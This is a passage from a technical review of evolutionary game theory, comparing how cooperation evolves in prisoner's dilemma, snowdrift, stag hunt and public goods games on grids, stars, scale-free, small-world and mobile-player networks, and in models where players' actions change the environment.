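The formulas above become unreliable when payoffs strongly influence copying. Hauert and Szabó simulated a donation game on a grid with four neighbours, using pairwise comparison with little noise. Pair approximation predicted that cooperators would survive if the benefit was more than about 4.4 times the cost. In the simulation, the benefit had to be about 48 times the cost. One reason is that grids contain many short loops. The approximation ignores these loops, so it gives the same result for a grid and a random network of the same degree, although cooperators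 did better on the random network. Cooperators still survived on both networks, which the weak-selection formula rules out for this copying rule.

In *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) made a much broader comparison. They set R = 1 and P = 0, then varied S and T to cover the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt. For each game, they compared grids with four, six and eight neighbours with random networks of the same degree, under several copying rules. The table summarises their results for two of these rules when half the players cooperate at the start.

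| Game | Copy a higher earner with a probability that rises with the difference | Always copy the highest earner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Almost no effect | More cooperation, mainly on grids with six or eight neighbours |
| Snowdrift | Less cooperation overall | More cooperation, mainly on grids with six or eight neighbours |
| Stag hunt | More cooperation | More cooperation |

The grid had almost no effect on the prisoner's dilemma under any rule except copying the highest earner. This is consistent with the b/c > k rule, which covers only a small part of the possible prisoner's dilemmas. With eight neighbours, weak selection and death-birth copying, defectors still win whenever T is above about 1.14 and S is below about −0.14. Most of the games that Roca and colleagues tested fall in this range.

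Roca and colleagues also found that having fewer neighbours does not always make a network's effect stronger. Under the first rule in the table, the effect weakened on random networks as players gained neighbours, but it grew stronger on grids. They attribute this to clustering, meaning that a player's neighbours are also linked to each other. On the grid with four neighbours, no two neighbours of the same player are linked, and the results were much the same as on a random network. On grids with six or eight neighbours, about 40% of such pairs are linked. Adding neighbours can therefore strengthen a network's effect if the new links also create tight local groups.

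### Coordination on the better outcome

Networks helped most reliably in the stag hunt, but the weak-selection equation does not explain all of that help. Ohtsuki and Nowak analyse a family of coordination games, one of which has R = 2.8, S = 0, T = 1 and P = 2. In this game, players score higher when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, but cooperating is risky if the partner might defect.

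When everyone meets everyone, cooperators need a starting share of about 53% to win. With three neighbours each, they need 58% under pairwise comparison but only 38% under death-birth copying. Having few neighbours can therefore make it harder or easier for cooperation to win, depending on which players' payoffs are compared.

Under pairwise comparison, the added term always favours the strategy that earns more at an even split. Under weak selection, it therefore cannot change which strategy wins a stag hunt that starts with equal numbers of each. Yet Roca and colleagues found that networks helped cooperators from an equal start, even when players compared themselves with one random neighbour. Their players never copied lower earners, so payoffs affected copying much more than the theory assumes. Some of the benefit also appeared on random networks, so shared neighbours cannot be the only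 cause.

### Games in larger groups

Many dilemmas involve more than two people at once. The standard public goods game works like the group games that Lin and colleagues studied. Here r is again the factor that multiplies contributions, not the snowdrift cost. On a regular network, each player hosts a game for itself and its k neighbours, so everyone plays in k + 1 groups of k + 1 people.

*Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* gives a replicator equation for multiplayer games on regular networks without triangles, under pairwise comparison and weak selection. Under this equation, selection favours contributors in this game only if r exceeds k + 1, which is the same condition as in a population without a network, and there is no longer a dilemma once r is that high.

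Death-birth copying lowers the threshold. For large networks without triangles, the meeting-time method gives the condition r > (k + 1)²/(k + 3). The last column of the table shows the share of each contributed unit that a player must get back before contributing is favoured.

| Neighbours (k) | Threshold, pairwise comparison | Threshold, death-birth | Personal return needed, death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|
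| 3 | 4 | 2.7 | 67% |
| 4 | 5 | 3.6 | 71% |
| 8 | 9 | 7.4 | 82% |

Having fewer neighbours helps here because each group is smaller, so a contributor gets back a larger share of the pot, and because the personal return needed for cooperation is lower.

A third strategy can make the network matter even under pairwise comparison. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* adds players who contribute and give up some of their own payoff to punish defectors. Without a network, adding these players does not solve the dilemma, because ordinary contributors benefit from the punishment without giving up any payoff for it. On a regular network, punishment above a certain strength can eliminate defectors. In other cases it creates a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, in which each of the three strategies gives way to another. The effect of having few neighbours therefore also depends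 on which strategies players can copy.

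## How do trees, small-world and scale-free networks compare with rings and complete networks?

Unlike rings and complete networks, scale-free networks and many trees have hubs. A hub plays more games than its neighbours, and more players consider copying it. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what the hubs do and on how a player's payoff is calculated from its games.

### A star on its own

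The simplest tree with a hub is a star. *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation* (Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues, 2018) shows that death-birth copying never favours cooperation on a star, however large the benefit. This and their other results assume the donation game and weak selection.

A leaf, meaning a player with only one neighbour, can copy only the hub, so payoffs matter only when the hub chooses which leaf to copy. With b = 3 and c = 1, the leaves around a cooperating hub earn 2 if they cooperate and 3 if they defect. Around a defecting hub, they earn −1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. Defecting leaves earn c more in both cases, so the hub is always more likely to copy a defector than if it picked a leaf at random.

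On the regular networks of the previous section, a cooperator could beat a competitor two steps away by having more cooperating neighbours. Two leaves of one star always have the same number of cooperating neighbours, because they share their only neighbour. The formula with meeting times gives the same result. On a star, one-step and three-step walks both run between the hub and a leaf, so t₁ and t₃ are equal and there is no threshold.

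### Joining stars together

Cooperation becomes possible once two stars are joined. Fotouhi and colleagues calculated the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation needs under death-birth copying on several such networks. The table gives their results for large stars, with payoffs averaged over each player's links.

| Network | Threshold for b/c |
|---|---|
| One star | Never |
| Two equal stars, hubs linked directly | 2.5 |
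| Two equal stars, hubs linked through one extra player | 3 |
| A star whose leaves are the hubs of much larger stars | 2 |
| Many stars, hubs linked in a ring | 1.5 |
| For comparison: a plain ring | 2 |

All these networks have an average degree of about 2, and all but the last two are trees. Knowing that a network is a tree, or how many links it has, is therefore not enough to predict whether it supports cooperation.

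The link between two hubs helps cooperators because it is a bottleneck. Leaves copy their own hub, and the hub nearly always copies one of its many leaves, so each star soon becomes uniform. The hubs rarely copy each other, so the stars then compete almost like two groups.

Suppose one star cooperates and the other defects. When the defecting hub revises its strategy, the cooperating hub earns about b − c and the defecting leaves earn 0. When the cooperating hub revises, its leaves earn b − c and the defecting hub earns about 0. Cooperators therefore earn about b − c more in both cases. But a strategy that has just reached a new hub must then spread to that hub's leaves, and while it does, cooperators earn c less than defectors. Under weak selection, these effects balance when 2(b − c) = c, which gives the threshold of b/c = 1.5 for many stars.

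With only a few stars, the threshold is higher because the first cooperator must take over its own star before it has any advantage. When this stage is included, the condition for m stars in a ring is (m − 1)(2b − 3c) > 2c. This agrees with Fotouhi and colleagues' formula for the threshold of b/c, (3m − 1)/(2m − 2), which also gives the right value for two stars.

The stars should also be similar in size. If one has ten times as many leaves as the other, linking their hubs gives a threshold of about 4.5 instead of 2.5.

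Bottlenecks also help cooperation in complete networks, but much less than in stars. If a single link joins two complete networks of n players each, the threshold grows roughly as n². Placing two intermediaries between them reduces it to about 4n, still far above the values for stars. This is probably because a new strategy that starts with one player has little chance of spreading through a complete network, whereas one that reaches a star's hub takes over the star about half the time without selection.

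Fotouhi and colleagues also calculated thresholds for real friendship networks, including those of schoolchildren and karate club members. In every case, the whole network was better for cooperation than the separate communities within it.

### What loops add

Trees have no closed loops. The effect of loops is easier to see when the networks being compared have the same degree. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* compares two networks of 10,000 players with eight neighbours each. One is a grid, where many of a player's neighbours are linked to each other. The other is a random regular network, which has so few short loops that the links around any player look like a tree.

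Half the players cooperated at the start, and the payoffs were R = 1 and S = P = 0. Everyone then repeatedly copied the highest earner nearby. The table shows how many players cooperated after 100 steps, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Temptation T | Grid | Random regular network |
|---|---|---|
| 1.45 | Still high | 19% |
| 1.60 | 43% | About 0.1% |
| 1.65 | 21% | About 0.1% |
| 1.67 | 0.02% | About 0.1% |

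Loops helped cooperators over a wide range of temptations. Above T = 5/3, very few cooperators survived on either network, but slightly more did on the one without loops.

The surviving clusters were mostly stars on the random network, rather than the solid rectangles described in an earlier section for the grid. In a star, a player and all eight of its neighbours cooperate. The player in the middle earns 8. Each neighbour earns only 1 but keeps cooperating because it copies the middle player. Pairs of stars with linked centres also survived.

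These stars could survive any temptation below 8, but they rarely form. A defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 2T, so once T exceeds 1.5, a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns too little to convert it. Most stars therefore stop growing before they are complete. The paper concludes that cooperation collapses because few clusters reach a stable shape, although the stable shapes are as resistant as before.

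Cooperators arranged in a star can persist if they copy the highest earner, because the high payoff of the player at the hub keeps the others cooperating. A star-shaped population never favours cooperation under death-birth copying, however, because the hub's payoff never affects anyone's choice.

### Cooperating hubs on scale-free networks

Scale-free networks became prominent in this field through a 2005 paper by Santos and Pacheco, *Scale-free networks provide a unifying framework for the emergence of cooperation*. Tomassini and colleagues describe the design and repeated the simulations with an average degree of 4. There were 10,000 players, half of them cooperators at the start. Each player added up its payoffs from all its neighbours, then looked at one random neighbour. If the neighbour had earned more, the player copied it with probability

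(π_j − π_i)/(D × k_max),

where D is the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs in the table, and k_max is the larger of the two players' degrees.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Santos and Pacheco set R = 1 and S = P = 0 and varied the temptation T. They found that cooperation was high throughout the range of T they studied, and much higher than on grids. The result was the same in the snowdrift game. Tomassini and colleagues obtained similar curves.

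A hub's high payoff helps spread its strategy. For example, a cooperating hub with 50 neighbours, half of whom cooperate, earns 25. If T = 1.5, a defecting neighbour with four links earns at most 6, when all four lead to cooperators. Even then, if it compares its payoff with the hub's, it switches to cooperation with probability (25 − 6)/(1.5 × 50), or about 0.25. Each neighbour that switches adds 1 to the hub's payoff, which makes the remaining defectors more likely to copy the hub.

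If the hub defects instead, it earns even more at first, 37.5. But its neighbours then copy it and stop cooperating, so its income falls. If all of them defect, the hub earns nothing, and it can then copy a cooperator that has a few cooperating neighbours elsewhere. Hubs therefore tend to keep their strategy only if they cooperate.

Cooperation on such networks still depends on a few players. After the population had settled, Tomassini and colleagues made one to five cooperating hubs defect. At T = 1.8, cooperation failed to recover in about a sixth of the prisoner's dilemma runs. Switching a few randomly chosen players had no lasting effect.

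### The easiest prisoner's dilemma

Santos and Pacheco's payoffs are unusually favourable to a cooperating hub because S, the payoff from cooperating with a defector, is 0. In a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the hub instead loses 1 on each link to a defector, so its total payoff is positive only if more than a third of its neighbours cooperate.

In *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks*, Ichinose and Sayama (2014) compared the two games. Their 5,000 players all defected at first, and cooperators appeared only through random changes of strategy. This is a hard test, because a new cooperating hub has almost nobody to earn from. Cooperation spread widely in the game with S = P = 0. In the donation game, they varied b from 1 to 2 and set c = b − 1. Cooperation survived only near the lower end of this range, for example at b = 1.1, where the benefit is eleven times the cost.

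*Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* (Antonioni and Tomassini, 2012) reports a similar result from a broader comparison. It fixed R = 1 and P = 0, varied T from 1 to 2 and S from −1 to 0, and again used summed payoffs. The networks had 4,000 players and an average degree of 8. Averaged over all these prisoner's dilemmas, only about 14% of players on scale-free networks cooperated.

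*Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (2019) studies populations in which some players, called zealots, never change strategy. With summed payoffs and an average degree of 6, scale-free networks considerably increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but only when zealots made up more than a quarter of the population. In the snowdrift game, a tiny fraction of zealots was enough for almost complete cooperation.

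### Summed or averaged payoffs?

The hub in the example above earns so much because it adds up payoffs from 50 games. If each player's payoff is instead averaged over its neighbours, the cooperating hub earns 0.5 and the defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 1.5, so the hub copies the defector.

Tomassini and colleagues repeated their simulations with averaged payoffs, and cooperation fell to roughly the levels that earlier studies had found on regular and random networks. They also divided each player's summed payoff by the player's number of links raised to a power d, so that d = 0 gives the sum and d = 1 the average. Cooperation fell steadily as d rose, at every level of temptation to defect. Antonioni and Tomassini found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma almost disappeared when payoffs were fully averaged.

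It is unclear whether summing or averaging is more realistic. Summing makes sense if a person with fifty contacts has fifty times as many dealings as a person with one. Averaging is more suitable if people have limited time, so those with many contacts meet each of them less often.

Antonioni and Tomassini also tried weighted mixtures of the summed and average payoffs. Cooperation fell as the average gained weight, but they describe the losses as limited in absolute terms, except in the snowdrift game. One reason may be that hubs keep a large advantage in most mixtures. Even if the average counts for 90% and the sum for 10%, a hub with 50 links collects 5.9 times its average payoff, compared with 1.3 times for a player with four links.

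### Adding a constant to every payoff

Adding the same amount to R, S, T and P can change who copies whom when payoffs are summed over unequal numbers of links. Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, calculate that adding a constant a to the payoffs of each game raises player j's total payoff minus player i's by a(k_j − k_i), regardless of who cooperates, where k_j and k_i are the players' degrees.

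In the earlier example, the cooperating hub has 50 links and its defecting neighbour has four:

| Added to every payoff | Hub earns | Neighbour earns | What happens when they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 6 | Neighbour copies hub with probability 0.25 |
| +1 | 75 | 10 | Neighbour copies hub with probability 0.87 |
| −1 | −25 | 2 | Hub copies neighbour with probability 0.36 |

Subtracting a constant is the same as charging a fee for each link. In this example, any fee above 0.41 leaves the hub worse off than its neighbour, so the direction of copying reverses. For this problem, Ichinose and Sayama cite a 2007 paper by Masuda, *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, whose title gives the result.

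The effect is large in simulations too. In Tomassini and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, subtracting 1 from every payoff reduced cooperation. Adding 5 made the outcome unpredictable, with high cooperation in some runs and mass defection in others. One would expect this if players copy hubs mainly because hubs have many links, since the outcome then depends on which strategy the hubs happen to have early on.

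Luthi and colleagues found similar changes in the snowdrift game, using 4,900 players with an average degree of 4. When they subtracted 1 from every payoff, scale-free networks seemed to have less cooperation than grids. When they added 1, scale-free networks had no more cooperation than random networks. So a ranking of networks based on summed payoffs can change when the same constant is added to or subtracted from every payoff.

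To fix this, Luthi and colleagues subtract the payoff that a player can guarantee itself in a single game (P in the prisoner's dilemma, S in the snowdrift game), then add up what is left. Adding a constant to the payoffs no longer changes the result. Scale-free networks still support more cooperation than random ones, though less than they do when payoffs are simply summed.

In the prisoner's dilemma of Santos and Pacheco, P is already zero, so this remedy leaves their result unchanged. But it only assumes that a link between two defectors is worth nothing to either of them. If maintaining such links substantially reduced players' payoffs, hubs would still be at a disadvantage.

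### Hubs or tight groups?

Many social networks have both hubs and tight groups of mutual acquaintances, while the standard scale-free network has very few such groups. Antonioni and Tomassini compared scale-free networks with model networks that more closely resemble human societies. The clustering coefficient was 0.36 in these social-type networks and 0.01 in the scale-free networks. The largest hubs were smaller in the social-type networks.

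When players summed their payoffs and looked at one random neighbour, scale-free and social-type networks both produced about 14% cooperation across the range of prisoner's dilemmas. Antonioni and Tomassini attribute this to hubs in the scale-free networks and to tight groups in the social-type ones.

Their results with averaged payoffs cast doubt on the second half of this explanation. Averaging removes only the hubs' extra income and leaves the groups intact, yet cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also vanished on the social-type networks. Under this copying rule, tight groups do not seem to sustain cooperation without unequal earnings.

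Groups mattered more when players copied the highest earner nearby. When payoffs were summed and players revised their strategies one at a time, more than half of the players on social-type networks cooperated on average across the prisoner's dilemmas. These networks still led slightly when payoffs were averaged. Roca and colleagues found a similar pattern on grids, where tight groups helped in the prisoner's dilemma mainly under the same copying rule.

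Hubs and groups did not sustain cooperation when the links kept changing. When Antonioni and Tomassini repeatedly moved randomly chosen players to new parts of the social-type network, cooperation fell, and it disappeared if players moved fast enough. They suggest that cooperators need stable surroundings to form clusters.

### Shortcuts, clustering and degree in small-world networks

Small-world networks combine several features that could each affect cooperation. Moving links to random places shortens the paths between players, breaks up tight groups and gives players different numbers of neighbours. Some versions add new links instead of moving old ones, which also raises the average number of neighbours.

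*Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on heterogeneous Newman-Watts small-world network* uses networks of the second kind. Adding shortcuts increased cooperation at T = 1.1, but each shortcut also gave two players an extra neighbour, so either the shortcuts themselves or the extra neighbours could explain the result. The paper also varied how many players served as hubs for the shortcuts. Cooperation was highest at an intermediate number of hubs when payoffs were summed, but the number of hubs hardly mattered when payoffs were averaged, so unequal earnings again seem to explain the effect.

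Morita (2008), in *Extended Pair Approximation of Evolutionary Game on Complex Networks*, extended the pair approximation to networks with clustering and unequal degrees, and found that more clustering is equivalent to having fewer neighbours. If so, clustering should help or harm cooperation in the same cases as having few neighbours does. For example, under pairwise comparison it should reduce cooperation in a snowdrift game where cooperators are already a minority.

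Morita also found that more variation in degree is equivalent to more movement by players. Movement mixes the population, which would normally weaken clusters of cooperators, so any benefit from hubs must come from something else, such as their larger summed payoffs.

### Is there a best average degree?

In the weak-selection theory for regular networks, death-birth copying favours cooperators more strongly the fewer neighbours they have. Simulations with stronger selection can give a different pattern. *Effects of average degree on cooperation in networked evolutionary game* (2006) reports that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma peaked at particular average degrees on random, small-world and scale-free networks.

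Ichinose and Sayama's simulations suggest how such a peak could arise at an intermediate degree. While cooperators are rare, extra links make them more likely to meet each other. Once cooperators are common, extra links mostly give defectors more of them to exploit, and bring the population closer to one where everyone meets everyone.

The effect of adding links also depends on how payoffs are counted. In these scale-free networks, raising the average degree from 4 to 16 reduced cooperation when payoffs were summed and increased it when they were averaged, so the difference in cooperation between the two methods shrank. Under averaging, cooperation also spread more often from players with few links, since hubs no longer earned more.

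These trends arise partly because there were no cooperators at the start. When Ichinose and Sayama started with half the players cooperating, the average number of neighbours made less difference. So no single number of neighbours is best, even for one type of network.

### Players who can move away

All the networks so far fix who plays with whom. If players can move away from those who don't cooperate, having few links may harm cooperation instead of helping it. *The evolution of cooperation in a mobile population on random networks* (Erovenko and Broom, 2023) simulates 50 players who can move, each with a home on the network.

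In each of ten rounds, players stay or pay a cost to move to a random neighbouring place. They are more likely to leave a group with many defectors. Everyone at the same place then plays a group game, in which a cooperator pays 0.04 and the others share a benefit of 0.4. After ten rounds, the players return home. One player reproduces, with a probability that rises with its total payoff, and its offspring replaces a player it meets nearby.

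Erovenko and Broom compared the chance that a single newcomer takes over with the chance it would have without selection. Their earlier work gives these results for the simplest networks:

| Network | Low movement cost (0 to 0.2) | High movement cost (0.4 to 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Favours cooperators | Protects whichever strategy is already established |
| Ring | Favours cooperators | Favours defectors |
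| Star | Helps newcomers of either type | Favours defectors |

Here cooperation does best on the complete network, less well on the ring and worst on the star. On a ring, cooperators who leave a group of defectors have few places to go. On a star, everyone who leaves home passes through the hub, where defectors can easily find cooperators.

Other networks differed from the complete network only when their average degree was low. Random regular networks gave the same pattern of results as the complete network from degree 6 upwards. Random networks with unequal degrees and scale-free networks did so from an average degree of about 10, and small-world networks with a tenth of their links moved did so from 12. Each player on the complete network has far more neighbours than this, at 49.

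Erovenko and Broom could distinguish the effects of shortcuts and degree because they varied them separately. With six neighbours per player and no shortcuts, selection favoured defectors when the movement cost was high, as on the plain ring. Rewiring a fifth of the links removed this advantage without changing the average degree. But the results never exactly matched those of the complete network, however many links were rewired.

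Erovenko and Broom suspect that the fixed average degree explains the remaining difference. But random regular networks with the same degree of 6 matched the complete network. The difference could instead come from moving links at random, which leaves some players with fewer than six neighbours. This would also explain why random networks with unequal degrees needed a higher average degree than regular ones.

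A second set of simulations started with half the players cooperating. Low-degree networks differed less from one another, but some matched the complete network only at a higher degree, up to 18 for small-world networks.

These thresholds do not carry over directly to players who stay in one place. On a fixed regular network of 50 players with b/c = 10, death-birth copying favours cooperation with up to seven neighbours but not with eight or more, according to the formula in the previous section. Having few neighbours therefore helps cooperators on the fixed network, whereas it can help defectors in the mobile population. In both models, though, the network seems to have its strongest effect when players have only a handful of neighbours, so it matters that Tu and colleagues' large networks may have differed in degree as well as shape.

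### Many local resources instead of one

*Evolution of Common-Pool Resources and Social Welfare in Structured Populations* (Lerat, Han and Lenaerts, 2013) compares a ring with scale-free networks in a resource game. It avoids this problem because both kinds of network have 100 players and an average degree of 4. Each player's position has its own stock, which the player shares with its neighbours, so restraint benefits the neighbours most. In Tu and colleagues' model, by contrast, everyone harvests from one pool.

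Each user of a stock may take up to an equal share per round. Different players take 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1 times this share. They harvest for 50 rounds before comparing payoffs with a neighbour, so their earnings reflect some of the damage to the stock from overharvesting.

If everyone meets everyone and the growth rate is 1, copying favours taking a fraction of 0.6, the largest of the six options that a stock can survive when everyone chooses it. By the model's equations, the stock settles at about 21% of its maximum if everyone takes 0.6, and at about 81% if everyone takes 0.4. A group that takes 0.4 therefore collects about 2.6 times as much per round.

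On the ring, everyone ended up taking 0.6 of their share in 92% of the simulations and their full share in the rest. Players on scale-free networks were more restrained on average, and their average payoffs were higher than on the ring. The most common fraction on these networks was 0.4, and some runs ended with 0.2.

Lerat and colleagues suggest that restraint spreads on scale-free networks because most stocks there have only a few users. This fits the previous section's results for group games, where members of smaller groups get back a larger share of what they contribute. Similarly, a player who shares a stock with two others bears more of the loss from depleting it than a player who shares with four.

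Another possible explanation is that hubs harvest from many stocks and so can earn more, as in Santos and Pacheco's simulations. Repeating the comparison with each player's payoff averaged over its stocks would help distinguish the two explanations. If restraint still spread, small groups would be the more likely cause.

### The five network types side by side

In the table, "either" means that summed and averaged payoffs give the same result.

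| Network | Average degree | Copying rule | Payoff count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | One less than the number of players | Pairwise comparison or death-birth, weak selection | Either | Donation game: cooperation never favoured |
| Ring | 2 | Pairwise comparison | Either | Donation game: cooperation never favoured |
| Ring | 2 | Death-birth, weak selection | Either | Donation game: favoured above b/c = 2 on a large ring |
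| Ring with local stocks | 4 | Pairwise comparison, S-shaped | Either | Usually the greediest harvest that the stock survives |
| Tree: one star | Just under 2 | Death-birth, weak selection | Either, since the hub's payoff has no effect | Donation game: cooperation never favoured |
| Tree: two equal stars joined at the hubs | Just under 2 | Death-birth, weak selection | Averaged | Donation game: favoured above b/c = 2.5 |
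| Small-world, mobile players | 6, at least a fifth of links moved | Birth-death | Total over ten rounds | Defectors lose the advantage they have on a ring when movement is expensive |
| Small-world, mobile players | 12 or more, a tenth of links moved | Birth-death | Total over ten rounds | Same pattern as on the complete network |
| Scale-free | 4 | Copy a random neighbour who earned more, with a probability that rises with the difference | Summed | Prisoner's dilemma with S = P = 0: high cooperation |
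| Scale-free | 4 | Same | Averaged | Same game: about as much cooperation as on regular and random networks |
| Scale-free with local stocks | 4 | Pairwise comparison, S-shaped | Hubs can earn from more stocks | More restraint and higher payoffs than on the ring |

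## What changes when players' actions alter the payoffs of the game?

In Tu and colleagues' resource game, a defector earns more than a cooperator as long as any stock is left. Depletion shrinks this advantage but never reverses it. In other models, the environment changes the payoff table itself, so the strategy that earns more in a rich environment can earn less in a depleted one. Players' actions also change the environment, and researchers call this two-way influence environmental feedback. For example, people have little reason to get vaccinated while a disease is rare, but if many refuse, outbreaks return and people again have a reason to get vaccinated.

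### A cycle without a network

Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, set out the model that most later work builds on. It follows the share x of cooperators and the state n of the environment, which runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (rich). Everyone meets everyone. A rich environment gives players a prisoner's dilemma, and in a depleted one cooperators and defectors swap payoffs:

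| | Depleted (n = 0) | Rich (n = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator meets cooperator | 5 | 3 |
| Cooperator meets defector | 1 | 0 |
| Defector meets cooperator | 3 | 5 |
| Defector meets defector | 0 | 1 |

In between, the payoffs are a weighted average of the two columns. With T, R, P and S taken from the rich column, the equations are

ε dx/dt = x(1 − x)[P − S + (T − R − P + S)x](1 − 2n)

dn/dt = n(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)].

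With these payoffs, the term in square brackets in the upper equation equals 1 + x. The parameter θ is the rate at which cooperators improve the environment, divided by the rate at which defectors damage it. A small ε means that the environment changes slowly compared with strategies.

Suppose almost everyone defects in a depleted environment. Cooperation has the higher payoff, so it spreads, and the environment recovers. Once n passes 1/2, defection has the higher payoff, so defectors take over and the environment declines again. With θ = 2, the population and environment stay constant if exactly a third of players cooperate and n = 1/2. From any other mixed starting point, they cycle around this point forever.

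The starting point determines how wide the swings are. At θ = 2, the quantity n(1 − n)[x(1 − x)/(1 + x)²]^ε stays constant, so the swings are easy to calculate. With ε = 0.1, a population that starts at x = 0.5 and n = 0.4 moves between 10% and 69% cooperators, while n stays between 0.39 and 0.61. If it starts at x = 0.9 and n = 0.01, each strategy in turn shrinks to less than one player in a trillion, so in any real population one would die out during the first cycle.

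Over a full cycle, x averages exactly 1/3 and n exactly 1/2, however wide the swings are, because gains and losses must cancel for the population to return to where it started.

These endless cycles depend on a symmetry in the payoffs. Weitz and colleagues also let the two columns differ freely, provided that cooperation is always better when n = 0 and defection is always better when n = 1. The outcome then depends on how much better the favoured strategy does against defectors, divided by how much better it does against cooperators, in each environment. If this ratio is larger in the rich environment, the swings grow, and the population spends longer and longer near the extremes. If it is larger in the depleted environment, the swings die down. In the table above, the ratio is 1/2 in both environments, so a slight change to the payoffs can make the swings either grow or die down.

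### One environment, a few neighbours each

A network can change the effective payoffs. In the earlier games with fixed payoffs, having few neighbours had the same effect as adding a term m to a cooperator's payoff against a defector and subtracting m from a defector's payoff against a cooperator. In games where players' actions alter the payoffs, m varies with the environment.

Stella and colleagues put the model on a regular network with death-birth copying. Players earn payoffs from games with their neighbours, but the whole population shares one environment. With the payoffs above, θ = 2 and three neighbours per player, the cycles died down, and the population settled at 33% cooperators and n = 0.91. They report that the cycles last forever when each player has nine neighbours.

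Their own equation contradicts the second result. Adding m to the payoffs keeps them in the general form that Weitz and colleagues analyse, so the ratios can be compared directly:

| Copying rule | m, depleted | m, rich | Ratio, depleted | Ratio, rich | Swings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, everyone meets everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Stay the same |
| Death-birth, k = 3 | 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.20 | Die down |
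| Death-birth, k = 9 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.44 | Die down |
| Birth-death, k = 3 | 3 | −3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Stay the same |

The swings also die down with nine neighbours, but more slowly. Near the balance point, their size halves about every 6.5 units of time, compared with 2.3 for three neighbours. The damping weakens gradually as players gain neighbours, and there is no number of neighbours at which lasting cycles suddenly begin.

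In this example, having fewer neighbours leaves the share of cooperators unchanged, although the paper's title says that lower degrees promote cooperation. Whatever the network, the environment stops changing only when a third of players cooperate, and a third is also the average over a cycle. Fewer neighbours improve the environment instead. It averages 0.5 when everyone meets everyone, and settles at 0.64 with nine neighbours and 0.91 with three. Death-birth copying favours cooperators more when they have few neighbours, so the environment has to become richer, and defection more tempting, before the two strategies do equally well.

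Stella and colleagues present the stable balance as a general result for prisoner's dilemmas, but it depends on the payoffs. The balance is stable only if T − R is larger than P − S, as in the table, where the differences are 2 and 1. If instead R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 2, the ratio for three neighbours is 2 in the rich environment and 1.21 in the depleted one. The swings would then grow, so having few neighbours would make the population less stable.

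### When a rich environment rewards cooperation

Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2025), in *Coevolutionary dynamics of feedback-evolving games in structured populations*, also use a regular network and one shared environment, but with birth-death copying. They prove that, for the same game, the cycles continue whatever the number of neighbours. This is because, under this copying rule, the network helps cooperators in a depleted environment exactly as much as it helps defectors in a rich one, so the two ratios stay equal (last row of the table).

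Their result about protecting the environment comes from a different game, in which a rich environment rewards cooperation and a depleted one rewards defection. They simply exchange the two columns of the payoff table. The equation for the environment stays the same, and the one for cooperators becomes

ε dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2n − 1)[1 + x + 3/(k − 2)].

Cooperators enrich the environment, which now makes cooperation more attractive, while defectors deplete it, which makes defection more attractive. Full cooperation in a rich environment and full defection in a depleted one are therefore both stable. Between them is an unstable equilibrium at x = 1/(1 + θ) and n = 1/2. A curve through this equilibrium separates the starting conditions that lead to one outcome from those that lead to the other.

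Wang and colleagues drew a million random starting points for each number of neighbours and measured the share that led to the rich environment. θ is how quickly cooperators restore the environment relative to how quickly defectors damage it. Having more neighbours increased this share when θ was high and reduced it when θ was low.

The result depends on how fast players copy compared with how fast the environment changes. If copying is very fast, everyone adopts the strategy that the environment currently rewards before the environment changes much. The starting value of n then decides the outcome, and about half of all starting points end well. If copying is slower, the initial mix of players can improve or damage the environment first. This raises the share of starting points that end well when θ is high, because even a minority of cooperators can improve conditions, and lowers it when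 θ is low. In the equation, the term 3/(k − 2) makes copying faster when players have few neighbours, which moves the share towards one half in both cases.

However, this equation leaves out part of the network's effect. Copying is also slower on a sparse network, because fewer links join players with different strategies and because each competitor's payoff depends partly on the other. If players average their payoffs over their neighbours, these effects multiply the speed of copying by (k − 2)²/(k(k − 1)), which is 1/6 for three neighbours and close to 1 for many. When payoffs are fixed, theorists can drop this factor because it only changes the unit of time. Here it matters because it slows copying relative to changes in the environment.

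Including the factor reverses the conclusion. With θ = 4 and ε = 0.1 but without the factor, about 57% of starting points lead to the rich environment when players have three neighbours, and 62% when they have very many. With the factor, the figure for three neighbours rises to about 66%, so having fewer neighbours now makes the rich environment more likely. The result for low θ should reverse in the same way. The simulations could not reveal this problem because they solve the same equations from random starting points instead of simulating individual players.

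Another of their results is less sensitive to speed. When the payoffs in a rich environment are T = 3.6, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, players there face a snowdrift game and can settle at a mixture of cooperators and defectors. Cooperators make up 62.5% of the mixture if everyone meets everyone and 87.5% if each player has three neighbours. In a fully depleted environment, cooperation needs this same share of cooperators to spread. Having few neighbours therefore raises cooperation where the environment survives but makes recovery from depletion harder, and Wang and colleagues found that fewer starting points then led to a rich environment. With T = 4.1, cooperators are a minority in the rich mixture. Having few neighbours then lowers both their share of that mixture and the share needed in a depleted environment, and more starting points lead to a rich environment.

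### A separate environment on every link

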